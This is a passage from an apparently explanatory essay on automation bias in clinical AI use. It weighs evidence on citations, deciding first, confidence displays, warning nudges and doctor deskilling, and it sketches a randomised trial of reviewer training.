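| Correct doctors who resisted wrong advice | 92% | 35% |

If the citations caused these differences, they made doctors more willing to accept both correct and incorrect advice. When only the doctor or only the model is right, a citation helps in 43 more of every 100 cases where the model is right and does harm in 57 more of every 100 where the doctor is right. Citations therefore improve the overall result only if the model is right in more than 57% of these disagreements. That may well be true of a very accurate model, but it would be a reason to follow the model more often, and would not show that citations help doctors supervise it.

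This pattern extends beyond citations. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, review research on medical education and conclude that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. An explanation is more useful if the reviewer can check it. A doctor can open a cited guideline to see whether it covers her patient, but if she is busy, she may trust the recommendation simply because it has a citation.

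### Deciding first

Another remedy is to make reviewers commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. Liu and colleagues recommend supervising trainee doctors this way, with trainees stating their diagnosis and reasoning first. This should make anchoring less likely, because the trainee has already considered the evidence. It also leaves a record of whether the AI changed the trainee's mind.

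Deciding first is not enough by itself. The study of citations used each doctor's unaided answer to judge whether the advice helped or harmed, and many doctors still gave up correct answers for wrong ones. People who have committed to an answer may also defend it against good advice, so deciding first could increase false overrides.

Related methods, known as cognitive forcing functions, make people stop and think before they accept an output. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested several of them on people who used AI to help with writing and had to say whether its plan and draft contained errors. A prompt about the plan's assumptions was associated with about 55% lower odds of an accurate answer than no prompt. Perhaps it drew attention away from the errors that mattered, or made people doubt sound work. In *Engaging with AI* (2025),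 reflective questions encouraged people to think more critically, but they still tended to follow the AI when it was wrong.

These methods also take time. If deciding before seeing the AI's answer adds two minutes to each of 60 cases a day, the reviewer loses two hours. That may be reasonable for cancer diagnoses, but it would remove most of the reason for using AI to sort routine claims. A hospital could instead ask for an initial answer in a random tenth of cases, which would take 12 minutes a day and still show how often reviewers change their answers after seeing the AI's.

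### Displayed uncertainty

There is somewhat better evidence for displaying the AI's confidence. In *Engaging with AI*, this helped people rely on the system more when it was right and less when it was wrong, whereas detailed explanations did not immediately change their reliance. The display only helps if the confidence shown is accurate, which someone has to check across many patients, as with the head-scan tool's scores.

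People's confidence is a poor guide to whether an AI tool is right. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians reached the right diagnosis 62.5% of the time when an AI tool suggested it and 40.0% of the time when the tool was wrong. They tended to feel more confident when using the tool, but their confidence did not match the tool's accuracy.

A third trial from the Pakistani group tested warnings on doctors who had already had AI training. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, randomly divided 72 doctors into two groups. Both could consult advice from ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, and the advice on three of them contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a numerical rating and a traffic light for each piece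 of advice. The ratings averaged the judgements of three language models from different families.

The doctors with the warnings scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is good evidence that a change to the screen can help people who have already taken a course, although the interval includes effects too small to matter much. The trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it can't show which helped.

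The traffic light may also work less well outside the experiment. The researchers inserted the errors on purpose, and other models might recognise such errors easily. Language models trained on similar material could share a natural error, and the doctor would then see a green light even though the tool was wrong. A hospital would need to test the warning system on the errors its tool actually makes.

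None of these studies compares a warning with training. The choice affects budgets, because a developer can add a warning for every user at once, while a hospital has to set aside hours to train each member of staff. The two could also work together if the training taught people how to respond to the warning.

### Whether doctors lose skills

All these remedies assume that the reviewer can still do the task. Pilots in simulators had more trouble with the mental work of flying than with the controls, and a colonoscopy study raises a similar worry about doctors.

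*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021. The software marks possible adenomas (growths that can become cancerous) on the screen during the examination. The centres then did some colonoscopies with AI and others without. The researchers compared unassisted colonoscopies from the three months before AI was introduced with those from the three months after.

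| | Colonoscopies | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI, unassisted | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI, unassisted | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI, assisted | 734 | 25.3% |

Unassisted detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors were experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. One explanation is that they had got used to waiting for the software to mark something and searched less carefully when it was off.

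The study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never received AI, so other changes during the same period may explain the fall. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for factors such as patients' age and sex, but such adjustments cannot cover every difference. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London replied that the number of colonoscopies had risen from 795 to 1,382, and that the heavier workload might explain the fall. He also doubted that experienced doctors would lose the skill in only three months.

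The assisted examinations give some support to the sceptics. Detection with AI was also lower than detection without AI had been before AI was introduced, although randomised trials suggest it should have risen. Sánchez describes one trial in which AI raised detection from 40.4% to 54.8%, and another in which it rose from 20.3% to 29.1%. The later patients in Poland may have had fewer adenomas. But it is also possible that the doctors had become worse at searching and that the software only partly made up for it.

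Sánchez treats findings from this kind of before-and-after study as reasons for further research rather than as demonstrated effects, and that seems right. The study justifies measuring unaided skill, but not telling patients that AI has made their doctors worse.

If the effect is real, its importance depends on how the clinic uses AI. A clinic that always uses AI may still find more adenomas than before, and would notice the loss of skill mainly during an outage. But its doctors would also be worse at finding the growths that the software misses.

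Trainees face a different danger, which Liu and colleagues call never-skilling. An experienced doctor who loses a skill may recover it with practice, but a student who always asks a chatbot for the possible causes of breathlessness may never learn to distinguish heart problems from lung problems. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* describes young pathologists as the most vulnerable to over-reliance. It recommends teaching them early about AI's limits and following up with them. Testing how confidence scores affect their training would take a dedicated long-term study, according to the paper.

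### What a decisive trial would measure

To settle whether training improves supervision, a trial would randomly assign working reviewers to different courses. One group could practise on real outputs with known errors and get feedback after each case. Another could spend the same number of hours on lectures about AI, and a control group could take a course on an unrelated subject. All three groups would use the same version of the same tool. After the trial, the control group could receive the better AI course.

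The researchers could randomly assign half the reviewers in each group to record their own answer before seeing the AI's. This would show whether deciding first works better than training, and whether people need both.

The main results would be the share of the AI's errors that reviewers catch and the share of its correct outputs that they wrongly override. Raees and Papangelis point out that agreement with an accurate system can raise performance even if people are only following it, so neither overall accuracy nor agreement with the AI would be enough. Experts would have to establish the right answers without seeing the AI output. Some cases should also have no AI output, so that the researchers could tell whether reviewers' mistakes came from bad advice or from the difficulty of the case.

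A course could teach people to catch more of an AI's errors but still make final decisions less accurate, if it also led them to override more of the AI's correct decisions. With an AI that errs in 5% of cases, training that raised the catch rate from 40% to 55% but also raised false overrides from 1% to 3% of correct decisions would increase the final error rate from 3.95% to 5.1%, slightly worse than the AI alone. The course would still look successful in a trial that reported only the errors caught.

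The trial might need about 75 reviewers in three groups, about as many people as Qazi and colleagues recruited for their trial of warnings. To detect a rise in the catch rate from 40% to 55% with 80% power, each group would need about 170 readings of wrong outputs if every reading were independent. Readings by the same person tend to be similar, so the real number is higher. If each reviewer read 20 wrong outputs and the correlation between one person's readings were 0.1, each group would need about 490 readings, or 25 reviewers. Each reviewer would also have to read many correct outputs, perhaps 80, because false overrides are rarer and harder to count.

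A single test after the course would not be enough, because people are more alert in a test than in ordinary work. Six months later, the researchers could add old cases with known errors to the reviewers' normal queue. The reviewers would have agreed to this in advance but would not know which cases they were. No current patient would depend on the answers, and the system would remove each planted case after the reviewer had dealt with it.

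If one case in 100 contains a planted error, a reviewer who handles 50 cases a day would see about ten planted errors in 20 working days. A group of 25 reviewers would see about 250, enough for a rough estimate of whether the effects of the training had lasted. The researchers should also record the time spent on each case, because reviewers who catch more errors by working half as fast may not be able to keep working that slowly after the trial ends.

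The same trial could test for deskilling. Half of the reviewers, chosen at random, would work without AI one day a week, and everyone would be tested without AI at the start, at six months and at twelve months. If only the reviewers with the weekly day without AI kept their skills, workload or a change in patients would be a much less plausible explanation than it is for the fall in the Polish clinics.
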